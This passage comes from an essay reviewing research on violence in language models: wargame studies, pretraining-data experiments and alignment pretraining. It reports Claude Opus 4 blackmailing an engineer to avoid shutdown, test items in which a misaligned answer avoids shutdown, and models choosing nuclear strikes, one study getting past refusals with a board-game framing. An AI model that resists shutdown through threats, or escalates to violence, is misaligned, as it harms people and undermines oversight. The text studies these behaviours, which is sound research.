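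People would probably show some of this calming too. A comment that a classifier labels as angry is unusually angry, so its author's next paragraph may well be milder. Xu and colleagues compared the models' continuations with the original posts, not with what the same people wrote next, so they may have overstated the effect. An angry post about carbon taxes is also very different from a fight, so the result may not apply to predictions of violence.

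### Mixing the common with the ideal

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general explanation for results like these. It argues that a model's samples have a descriptive component, which reflects what is common, and a prescriptive one, which reflects an ideal. The penalty formula has the same structure, with the base model's probabilities as the descriptive component and the reward as the prescriptive one.

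The 2025 paper extends the team's earlier GPT-4 experiments to 500 concepts and 15 models. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the team's summary, reports that the pull towards the ideal is stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning or training on human preferences. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor, and the recovery times it recommended tended to be shorter than the average, in the direction of its ideal. The summary does not establish how much of the ideal comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

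Violence would be a natural case for this theory, since its ideal amount is usually zero. The 2024 version of the work included two related questions, which the researchers compared with people's answers:

| | Average | Ideal | First number that came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils bullied, GPT-4 | 27.6% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Pupils bullied, people | 17.6% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| A country's conflicts per decade, GPT-4 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
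| A country's conflicts per decade, people | 11.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

GPT-4 moved towards the ideal for bullying and away from it for conflicts, while people did the reverse. Both of GPT-4's answers fit its tendency to give small numbers, so they are weak evidence about violence. The effect was clearer for the invented hobby of glubbing, where the true average was about 45 hours. GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was healthy and 36.5 when it was unhealthy.

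The theory also complicates the meaning of "normal". In another experiment, GPT-4 read descriptions of examples, such as a teacher who knows her subject but bores her class. It rated how average each example was, how ideal it was, and how good or typical it was of its category. In 39 of 46 cases, the third rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal one. One question used for the third rating asked whether the description was a "good example", which may have invited praise, but the answers closely matched those to the two questions that didn't use the word "good".

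An assistant asked for a "normal" quarrel might therefore describe a civilised one, in which both people shout a little and then apologise. This wouldn't show that it underestimates how many quarrels turn violent, because its answer could reflect both a correct estimate and disapproval of violence. Researchers should avoid the word "normal" and ask separately how many quarrels in 1,000 end in a blow and whether hitting someone would be acceptable.

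### When an assistant underestimates danger

Lowering the rate of violence can make some predictions less accurate. Attacks on people walking home are far more common in text than in life, but text may be fairly accurate about how often armed bank robberies turn violent. Suppose that half of them do, and that the base model also gives a probability of 50%. The penalty from the pub example would reduce the assistant's probability to 6%, which is far too low. The same assistant would still give 2% for an attack on the walk home, far above the true figure of one in 10,000.

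An underestimate matters most when it changes a decision. Suppose someone asks whether to meet a former partner who has been sending hostile messages, and they should stay away if the risk of an attack is above 2%. If the true risk is 10%, the penalty would reduce the assistant's estimate to 0.7%, and it would advise going. The assistant may give better advice if it states the risk directly instead of imagining how the meeting would go, since assistants are often better at describing distributions than at sampling from them.

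Wu and Shi point out that people already use models to weigh disputes, moderate posts and stand in for research participants. A simulated neighbourhood built from overly charitable assistants could make feuds look rarer than they are. Calibrating the models' answers against human data can partly correct exaggerated reports of kindness, but Wu and Shi argue that it can't restore a weak internal signal for malice. Their grudge experiment suggests that more background may help, because Gemma readily named malice once the story gave a reason for it. Users would have to supply that background, though, and someone who has lived with a partner's threats for years may not think to mention them.

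## Whether models that predict violence also choose it

AI assistants tend to predict less malice from fictional characters than people do, yet some have ordered nuclear strikes in simulated international crises. Researchers have counted models' violent choices most closely in these simulations, so the results are directly relevant to whether models act as though violence were normal.

### How a language-model wargame works

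In a wargame, players make decisions for a country or a commander in an invented conflict. When a language model plays, a program sends it a prompt that describes its country, the rules and the events so far, and lists the permitted actions. The model usually writes some reasoning and then picks an action. In games with several turns, the program works out the effects, adds them to the history and sends the next prompt.

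When a model playing a state chooses to attack, it may be predicting what that state would do or deciding what it should do. In military exercises, an officer who plays the enemy may order an attack because the enemy would, even if she would never recommend one herself. A model that acts for an expansionist state might likewise be continuing a story about such a state. If the model controlled real weapons, the attack would do the same harm either way. But the distinction matters for whether violence is normal to the model, because a model can accurately predict that an aggressive state will attack without approving of it.

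Changing the role a model is asked to play can help separate predicting violence from choosing it. A model that predicts well should choose differently as a pacifist than as a warmonger, but its choices should change less if it has firm preferences of its own.

### A base model with nuclear weapons

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested a base model and four assistants. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries, named after colours, over 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention that the game was a simulation.

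Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. These are the shares of all actions in the "neutral" scenario, which began without an attack, with even choice among the 27 options for comparison:

| Player | Violent escalation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Even choice | 14.8% | 7.4% |

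GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training, launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game. GPT-4 launched none in roughly 7,600 actions. If those actions were independent, GPT-4's true rate would probably be below one strike in 2,500 actions, and post-training would have lowered the log-odds of a strike by more than 5.

The result is suggestive but weak evidence about pretraining text. As the last row of the table shows, the base model used nuclear weapons about as often as a player choosing at random would, though the comparison is rough because countries without nuclear weapons couldn't launch them. It chose other violent actions much less often than a random player would. A model that only partly followed the task could produce these figures without having learned that war is normal. Its written reasoning fits that explanation. Once it recited the opening text of *Star Wars* and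 then started peace negotiations. Another time it wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" and expanded its army. Some of its reasoning was more relevant and more alarming, such as "We have it! Let's use it" before a full nuclear attack.

The comparison with the assistants has other problems. GPT-4-Base accepted only a short prompt, so Rivera and colleagues left out the history of past actions. This probably mattered little, since removing the same history from the prompts of three assistants didn't significantly change how much they escalated. The sampling method also discarded the least likely tokens, which could have hidden rare strikes by the assistants. The study can't separate reporting bias from amplification, because it tested only one base model and didn't measure that model's training text.

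The neutral scenario wasn't entirely neutral either. Orange's goals, for example, included regaining its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". Blue, Orange, Purple and Red tended to take the most severe actions, while Green, Pink and Yellow were rarely as violent. This suggests the models were partly predicting how such countries would behave. When the researchers removed the countries' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer severe actions.

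No people played this game. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but a fair comparison would need people to play under the same rules.

### Comparisons with human players

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made such a comparison. They gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams advised the president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The 21 possible actions didn't include nuclear weapons.

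GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings and were told to simulate a team of people accurately, so the experiment tested how well they predict people's choices more than what they would choose themselves. The models' choices showed no statistically significant difference from the experts' on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a lenient standard of agreement, because a study with only 48 human teams could miss moderate differences.

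The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some ways. In the first move, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. In the second, all three more often increased weapons production, GPT-3.5 more often called up reserves or drafted civilians, and GPT-4o more often chose clandestine operations. Some of these actions aren't violent themselves but raise the risk of war. Most worryingly, adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

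In the main comparison, each model wrote out the team's discussion before choosing. The simulated experts made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, even when the prompt told them to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Without a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had predicted less aggression than the human experts chose, so this change brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts.

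The models also failed the test of changing the role, because describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. So those choices weren't good predictions of what the people described would do. The models may have been following a standard story of how a crisis between the United States and China unfolds.

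*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with less experienced people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus were given four crisis exercises that groups of American MBA students had played. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picking would match the students 17 to 33% of the time, and second-round agreement was little better than chance. But another group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and the study doesn't measure how much people agree with each other.

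All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, but their choices were moderate compared with the models'. Even as the severity rose, the models mostly cited cooperation, stability and reducing risk as their reasons, so a model's peaceful explanation is poor evidence that its choice was peaceful. A more severe choice was not necessarily more violent, however, because the options also included economic and political measures.

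### How the rules change the rate

Recent studies of simulated nuclear crises have found very different rates of nuclear use, sometimes for the same model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached or exceeded the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

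These figures may overstate actual use, because two of the higher levels are only threats of a larger strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

The models in this study both forecast violence and chose it, which allows a rough test of whether the two go together. Over the whole tournament, GPT-5.2 underestimated how far its opponents would escalate, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. Yet Claude reached the nuclear level in one more game than Gemini did, and GPT-5.2 reached it in all eight of its games with a deadline. Three models are too few to settle the question, but these results show little sign that expecting more violence leads a model to choose more of it.

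In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of running a game. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios in which a nuclear-armed state could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and ran each prompt five times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

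The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude never did. Use of conventional force was more common, and Llama recommended it in 26% of responses.

Which state the model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other models. Answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24%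 of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game in which launching a nuclear strike always wins. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, and the enemy can't retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent tells the model that the country's leaders expect it to win, and doesn't mention civilians. Touchent ran nine models 30 times in each condition. In the English runs, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when their country was about to win without a strike, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its country would otherwise lose and in none of the others.

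GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these nuclear studies, and its results varied enormously:

| Test | What counts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues' 76 crises | Recommending nuclear use | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reaching the nuclear level at least once | 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reaching the nuclear level at least once | 100% of games |
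| Touchent's game in English | Launching | 100% of responses |

Part of the difference comes from counting strikes per game rather than per turn, since a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. But a 2% chance per turn would lead to a strike in only about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length for games with a deadline. The rest must come mainly from the situations and the rules. A fixed attitude to violence can't explain these results, but a conditional one might, like that of people who accept killing only in self-defence.

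The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and the rates may not apply to them.

### Rewards, menus and strategic writing

If violence were normal to these models, we would expect them to choose it even in games that didn't encourage it. Most of the high rates of violence come from games that encouraged it. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. No model ever made a concession, which Payne finds alarming, but conceding would usually have meant losing territory. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, in a scenario where it had been briefed that success required "decisive nuclear action".

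The roles also encouraged violence. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". Gemini then used that last phrase to describe its own style, which Payne presents as evidence of the model's strategic personality. Payne points out that the models kept distinct styles whichever side they played, so the role can't explain everything, but some of Gemini's bravado was in its instructions.

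Knowing that a scenario is a game could also make a model more violent. People bomb cities in board games without approving of it, and many would probably launch in Touchent's game, though that study didn't test people. Touchent used a board-game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Results from older models are some evidence against the game framing as an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' study after reading that their actions had real consequences. Telling three assistants that the scenario was purely a simulation didn't significantly raise their escalation scores.

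A list full of violent options can also raise the rate of violent choices, because a model has to pick something from it. Two of the five options in Jensen and colleagues' crises were nuclear, so random choice would produce a nuclear threat or strike 40% of the time. Every model chose those options much less often than that, so the list alone doesn't explain their choices. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the benchmark's topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed resembled listed options with conditions attached.

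The remaining explanation is the training text. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Payne suggests that Cold War strategists often treated small nuclear weapons as usable. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested its own. If they are right, the cause would be specialised writing on strategy rather than the excess of murders in news and fiction.

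Touchent's comparison of languages offers an indirect clue. When the same rules were given in Japanese instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the two sides were level, and from 40% to zero when its country was already winning. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

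Touchent proposes that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. If so, a lot of writing about violence could make a model less willing to choose it, depending on how writers treat the subject. However, Touchent didn't examine the models' training data, and French also reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when its country was winning, which a history of nuclear bombing can't explain. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

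Moral and legal considerations in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played countries in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Emphasising international law and Greenlanders' right to self-determination brought escalation nearly back to its original level.

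### Choosing violence without approving of it

A model can choose violence because it leaves out the moral question, rather than because it judges violence acceptable. In Touchent's English runs where Claude Sonnet's country was already winning, the model launched in 11 of the 17 runs whose reasoning contained no moral vocabulary and in 1 of the 13 whose reasoning contained some. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the outputs, and the words may accompany a decision without causing it. Still, the result suggests that Sonnet rarely launched when its reasoning mentioned the deaths, which is hard to reconcile with general approval of killing.

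Measuring approval requires asking about it directly. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in many countries to rate how justifiable violence against other people is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Asking models the same question would allow a comparison with people's stated views, and asking about particular cases, such as self-defence or revenge, would show where models and people differ. But a low rating wouldn't predict a model's conduct, since several of the models that refused to discuss a nuclear strike took part when it was a move in a game.

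## Whether violent training text is the cause

In 2018, three MIT researchers trained a neural network to caption pictures, using captions from a Reddit forum about people's deaths. They named it Norman, after the killer in Hitchcock's *Psycho*, and compared its captions for Rorschach inkblots with those of a standard network, as Kessler reports in *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman* (2018). According to the World Economic Forum's *Meet the world's ‘first psychopath AI’* (2018), the standard network captioned one blot as a vase of flowers, while Norman captioned it as a man shot dead. For another blot, the standard network's caption described an umbrella and Norman's described a man electrocuted while crossing the street.

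*Norman*, the MIT Media Lab's page about its captioning model of the same name, concludes that biased data is often to blame when people call an algorithm biased. That is surely right about Norman, but Norman is an extreme case. All its training captions came from a forum about death, so it had no reason to produce peaceful ones. In the web collections that developers use, only a few per cent of pages are about hatred or violence. We can't infer from Norman how those pages affect a model that also learns from recipes, manuals and football reports.

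### Why a finished model can't show the cause

A high rate of violence in a finished model could have many causes. The opening text may resemble a crime report, the rules of a game may reward attacks, or the model may barely follow the task, as GPT-4's base version may have done in its wargame. Finding violent text in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the violence. Gehman and colleagues searched GPT-2's training corpus to understand the "root cause" of its toxic output, and found toxic documents. But almost any large collection of web pages contains some, and their presence doesn't show what GPT-2 would have written without them.

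The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the suspect text. If everything else stays the same, the effect of that text on the log-odds of violence is

$$\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose the base model in the pub example gives an attack a probability of 25%, and an identical model trained without any descriptions of attacks gives it 5%. The descriptions then raise the log-odds of an attack by 1.85. The remaining 5% must come from something else, perhaps from passages that imply a risk of attack without describing one, such as a mother telling her son not to walk home alone.

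Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for a purpose-built experiment, because models from different companies also differ in size, design and post-training. Even in a purpose-built experiment, researchers who remove violent text must train on less text, repeat some of what remains or add something new, and each choice changes more than the amount of violence. If they add gardening pages, for example, some of the effect may come from those pages.

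### Taking toxic text out

No experiment described here varied violent text alone, but several varied toxic or harmful text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public collections. To test toxicity filters, they scored every document with Perspective API, removed those above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest. These are some of the results for C4:

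| Text removed | Toxic continuations of prompts about social groups | Recognition of hate speech (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 84.2 |
| Most toxic 14% | 2.4% | 82.8 |
| Most toxic 39% | 1.2% | 75.6 |
| Least toxic 8% | 4.8% | 85.7 |

The heaviest filter reduced the log-odds of a toxic continuation by 1.2. This is good evidence that toxic text causes some toxic output, since the models differed only in their training text. Removing the *least* toxic text seems to have made toxic continuations more likely. The margins of error overlap for that comparison, but two other measures of toxic output also rose.

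The filters also made the models worse at recognising hate speech, even though Longpre and colleagues trained every model further on labelled examples before testing it. The figures in the table come from a test set designed to fool detectors. On two of the other three sets, the heaviest filter lowered scores by less than two points, so filtering mostly affected the harder judgements.

The result is somewhat circular, because Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output. Since Perspective's toxicity score mostly measures rudeness, we can learn little from the experiment about whether a model trained on fewer descriptions of massacres would produce fewer of them.

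Other filters had less clear effects. Removing low-quality pages from C4 increased toxic output by 7 to 11%, averaged over three measures, but removing the highest-quality pages also increased it, by about 10%. The earlier finding that quality filters keep news and discard shopping pages might explain the first increase, but not the second. Some of this may be noise. The paper gives two figures for the unfiltered C4 model's rate of toxic continuations about social groups, 3.9% in one set of results and 3.4% in another, and that gap is about as large as some of the apparent effects.

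Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the other collection, the Pile. Books were its most toxic source, and leaving them out reduced toxic output by about 6%. This is the study's most relevant comparison for concerns about murders in novels, but the effect is small and again close to the noise.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small OLMo models, with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of web text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance. Up to a 20% share, the base model's output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text increased.

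They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it wrote. These are the toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about demographic groups:

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
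| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after every treatment that model was less toxic than the one trained without it. Whether the text appears harmful or helpful therefore depends on whether a study tests base models or treated ones. In the three-part equation, the toxic text raised the base model's rate but made the later downward shift larger.

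Li and colleagues explain this with the geometry of a model's internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to put them in, so some concepts share. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, with length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

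If the same happens with violence, a model that had seen little of it might represent stabbing and surgery in almost the same direction. With an entanglement of 0.9, moving the model away from stabbing would also move it nine-tenths as far from surgery, and it would become worse at writing about hospitals. More examples of stabbings would help separate the two, and developers could then suppress stabbing with less damage to surgery.

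The evidence for this in the real models is weaker. Linear probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average. Strong steering also did damage that the toxicity scores don't show. It raised the 4chan model's average loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model.

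Comparing the two models at similar losses is therefore fairer. The 4chan model still did better on the prompts about demographic groups, where weak steering brought its toxicity to 16.3 at a loss of only 2.65. On Gehman and colleagues' prompts, its advantage disappeared at higher losses, where it scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88.

The design also doesn't show which feature of 4chan text matters. The posts are abusive, but they are also short, informal and full of slang, and the study didn't train a model on an equal amount of text from a polite forum. 4chan posts also have little in common with war memoirs. The safest conclusion is that training text can make a behaviour more common in a base model and easier to remove afterwards, and that this could also apply to violence.

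### Keeping the subject and changing its treatment

Filtering can also backfire when the aim is a model that refuses harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They gave all the models safety training, followed by some harmless training on mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training. Then they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

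| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of riskier ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on the worst pages | 20.0% |

Adding a warning tag to harmful passages in the pretraining data, and steering the model away from that tag when it generates text, reduced the figure to about 8%.

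Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the safest pages never learns how to respond to unsafe ones. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at recognizing toxic text. A model can't easily refuse to help with a poisoning if it has trouble telling that someone is planning one.

One of the rewritten pages originally advertised a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in the flat language of a catalogue ("13 images", "0 image comments"). In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains why the lynching was wrong. Both versions include the killing, so a count of violent pages would hardly change. If rewriting such pages makes models safer, how writers present violence matters more than how much of it the text contains.

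The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the added text differed from the original in other ways. A Llama model that had already been through post-training wrote the new versions and the moral lessons, so the new models may have picked up some of its behavior. Complying with a harmful request is also different from predicting violence, so the results don't show whether the safer models predicted fewer attacks in stories. They might well have predicted just as many.

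### Stories about AI behaviour

The closest test of whether text about bad conduct leads to bad conduct used text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other pages in its place. The other two had ordinary text plus stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

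The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, but it would help an AI pursue its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The stories matched 2,671 of the situations but not the other 1,503.

| Text about AI | Misaligned answers, matched situations | Misaligned answers, other situations |
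|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect. They lowered the log-odds of misaligned answers by 2.1 in situations that matched the stories, and the effect extended to situations the stories didn't cover. The stories about badly behaved AI had a much weaker effect, raising misaligned answers by six points in matched situations and not at all in others.

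A model with no tendency in either direction would give misaligned answers 50% of the time by guessing, so the 45% and the 51% are hard to interpret. Guessing can't explain the 9%, so the experiment is much better evidence that good examples improve conduct than that bad examples worsen it.

Misaligned answers fell by 14 and 18 points after filtering, a clearer sign that ordinary text does some harm. But the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as alarming writing, so the result shows that writing about AI in general contributes to misaligned answers, not that stories about evil machines are responsible.

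Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave 9% misaligned answers and the model trained on ordinary text gave 34%. The model trained on bad examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, much as we would expect from Li and colleagues' results. But the harm outlasted post-training in some versions where the stories about badly behaved AI came late in training, so the timing of text may matter as well as its content.

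The researchers trained each version only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary by chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which helps explain why experiments like this are rare.

### OpenAI's attempt at a larger scale

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, but no safety training, which might have hidden the stories' effect.

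On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller, and in more realistic tests the gaps mostly disappeared. The two models trained on stories got similar scores on most conversation tests, and both did as well as or better than the model with no stories. When the models worked as agents on tasks such as coding, their average scores were statistically indistinguishable. On one benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

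If bad examples simply taught bad conduct, that model should have been the worst of the three. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation. They suggest that both kinds of story may have made misbehaviour a more prominent subject, which could help a model learn good conduct in later training. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

The amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. In one version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added only about 500 million tokens of stories near the end of training and still found large effects. The bigger differences are that OpenAI's model was more capable, had much more training after the stories, and was tested on tasks that looked less like the stories. A violent tendency learned from text could fade in the same way. It could also persist, because OpenAI tested only one kind of story,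 while real models are trained on many kinds of violent text throughout pretraining.

### Why text about AI may be a special case

These results may not apply to writing about human violence. Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, so stories about AI describe the character it has to play, which novels about human murderers do not. If the persona account of training is right, training on a million more murders could make a model better at writing murderers and raise the rate of violence in its stories without changing how the assistant behaves.

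Training data also contains much more writing about violence than about AI assistants. Before large language models existed, few people had written about what an AI assistant should do in a difficult situation, so a relatively small number of new stories could change how a model predicts an assistant will behave. People have been writing about violence for thousands of years. About 3.8% of the pages in FineWeb discuss or promote hatred or violence. Adding another 1% of violent text, the same scale as the AI stories, would raise that share only to about 4.8%, which would probably change a model's predictions about people much less.

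But an assistant is sometimes given another role, such as leading a nuclear power in a wargame. The relevant examples in its training text are then generals and presidents, and writing about human violence could affect what it chooses. A model trained on thousands of stories about a well-behaved AI might still order a strike if it treated the role as that of an ordinary head of state.

### Fiction about evil AI and Claude's blackmail

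Anthropic has given a similar explanation for a real failure. In tests with an invented company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop the engineer from shutting it down. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind this explanation, is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction and attributing much of the behavior to gaps in safety training. Almost all of that training used ordinary conversations, in which Claude had no tools such as email. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

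Two of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had shaped how the model portrays Claude and science fiction had shaped how it portrays AIs in general. The researchers also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

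Neither result shows that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could correct a tendency that came from somewhere else. Another treatment that used no stories worked at least as well. After training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised *users* about ethical dilemmas, the average rate of misconduct in three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. To test the explanation directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without fiction about evil AI and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, but it was too weak for such a test.

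Anthropic and OpenAI also reached different conclusions about whether the benefit lasts. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems. Anthropic's documents also emphasised the reasons for good conduct. The disagreement is smaller on blackmail, where OpenAI's model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples.

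Blackmail isn't violence under the definition used here, since nobody uses force, but the case is a reason for caution about tracing a behaviour to particular training text. A company with full access to its own training data has offered a plausible explanation of which text caused the behaviour, and the evidence for it is still indirect.

### Violent answers from lists of numbers

A model can start giving violent answers after training on text with no violence in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a "teacher" model some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

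The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also reports that number lists from a broadly misaligned teacher made the student misaligned. The researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to a summary by Nature Asia, but the student still produced harmful answers. The headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, comes from one of those answers.

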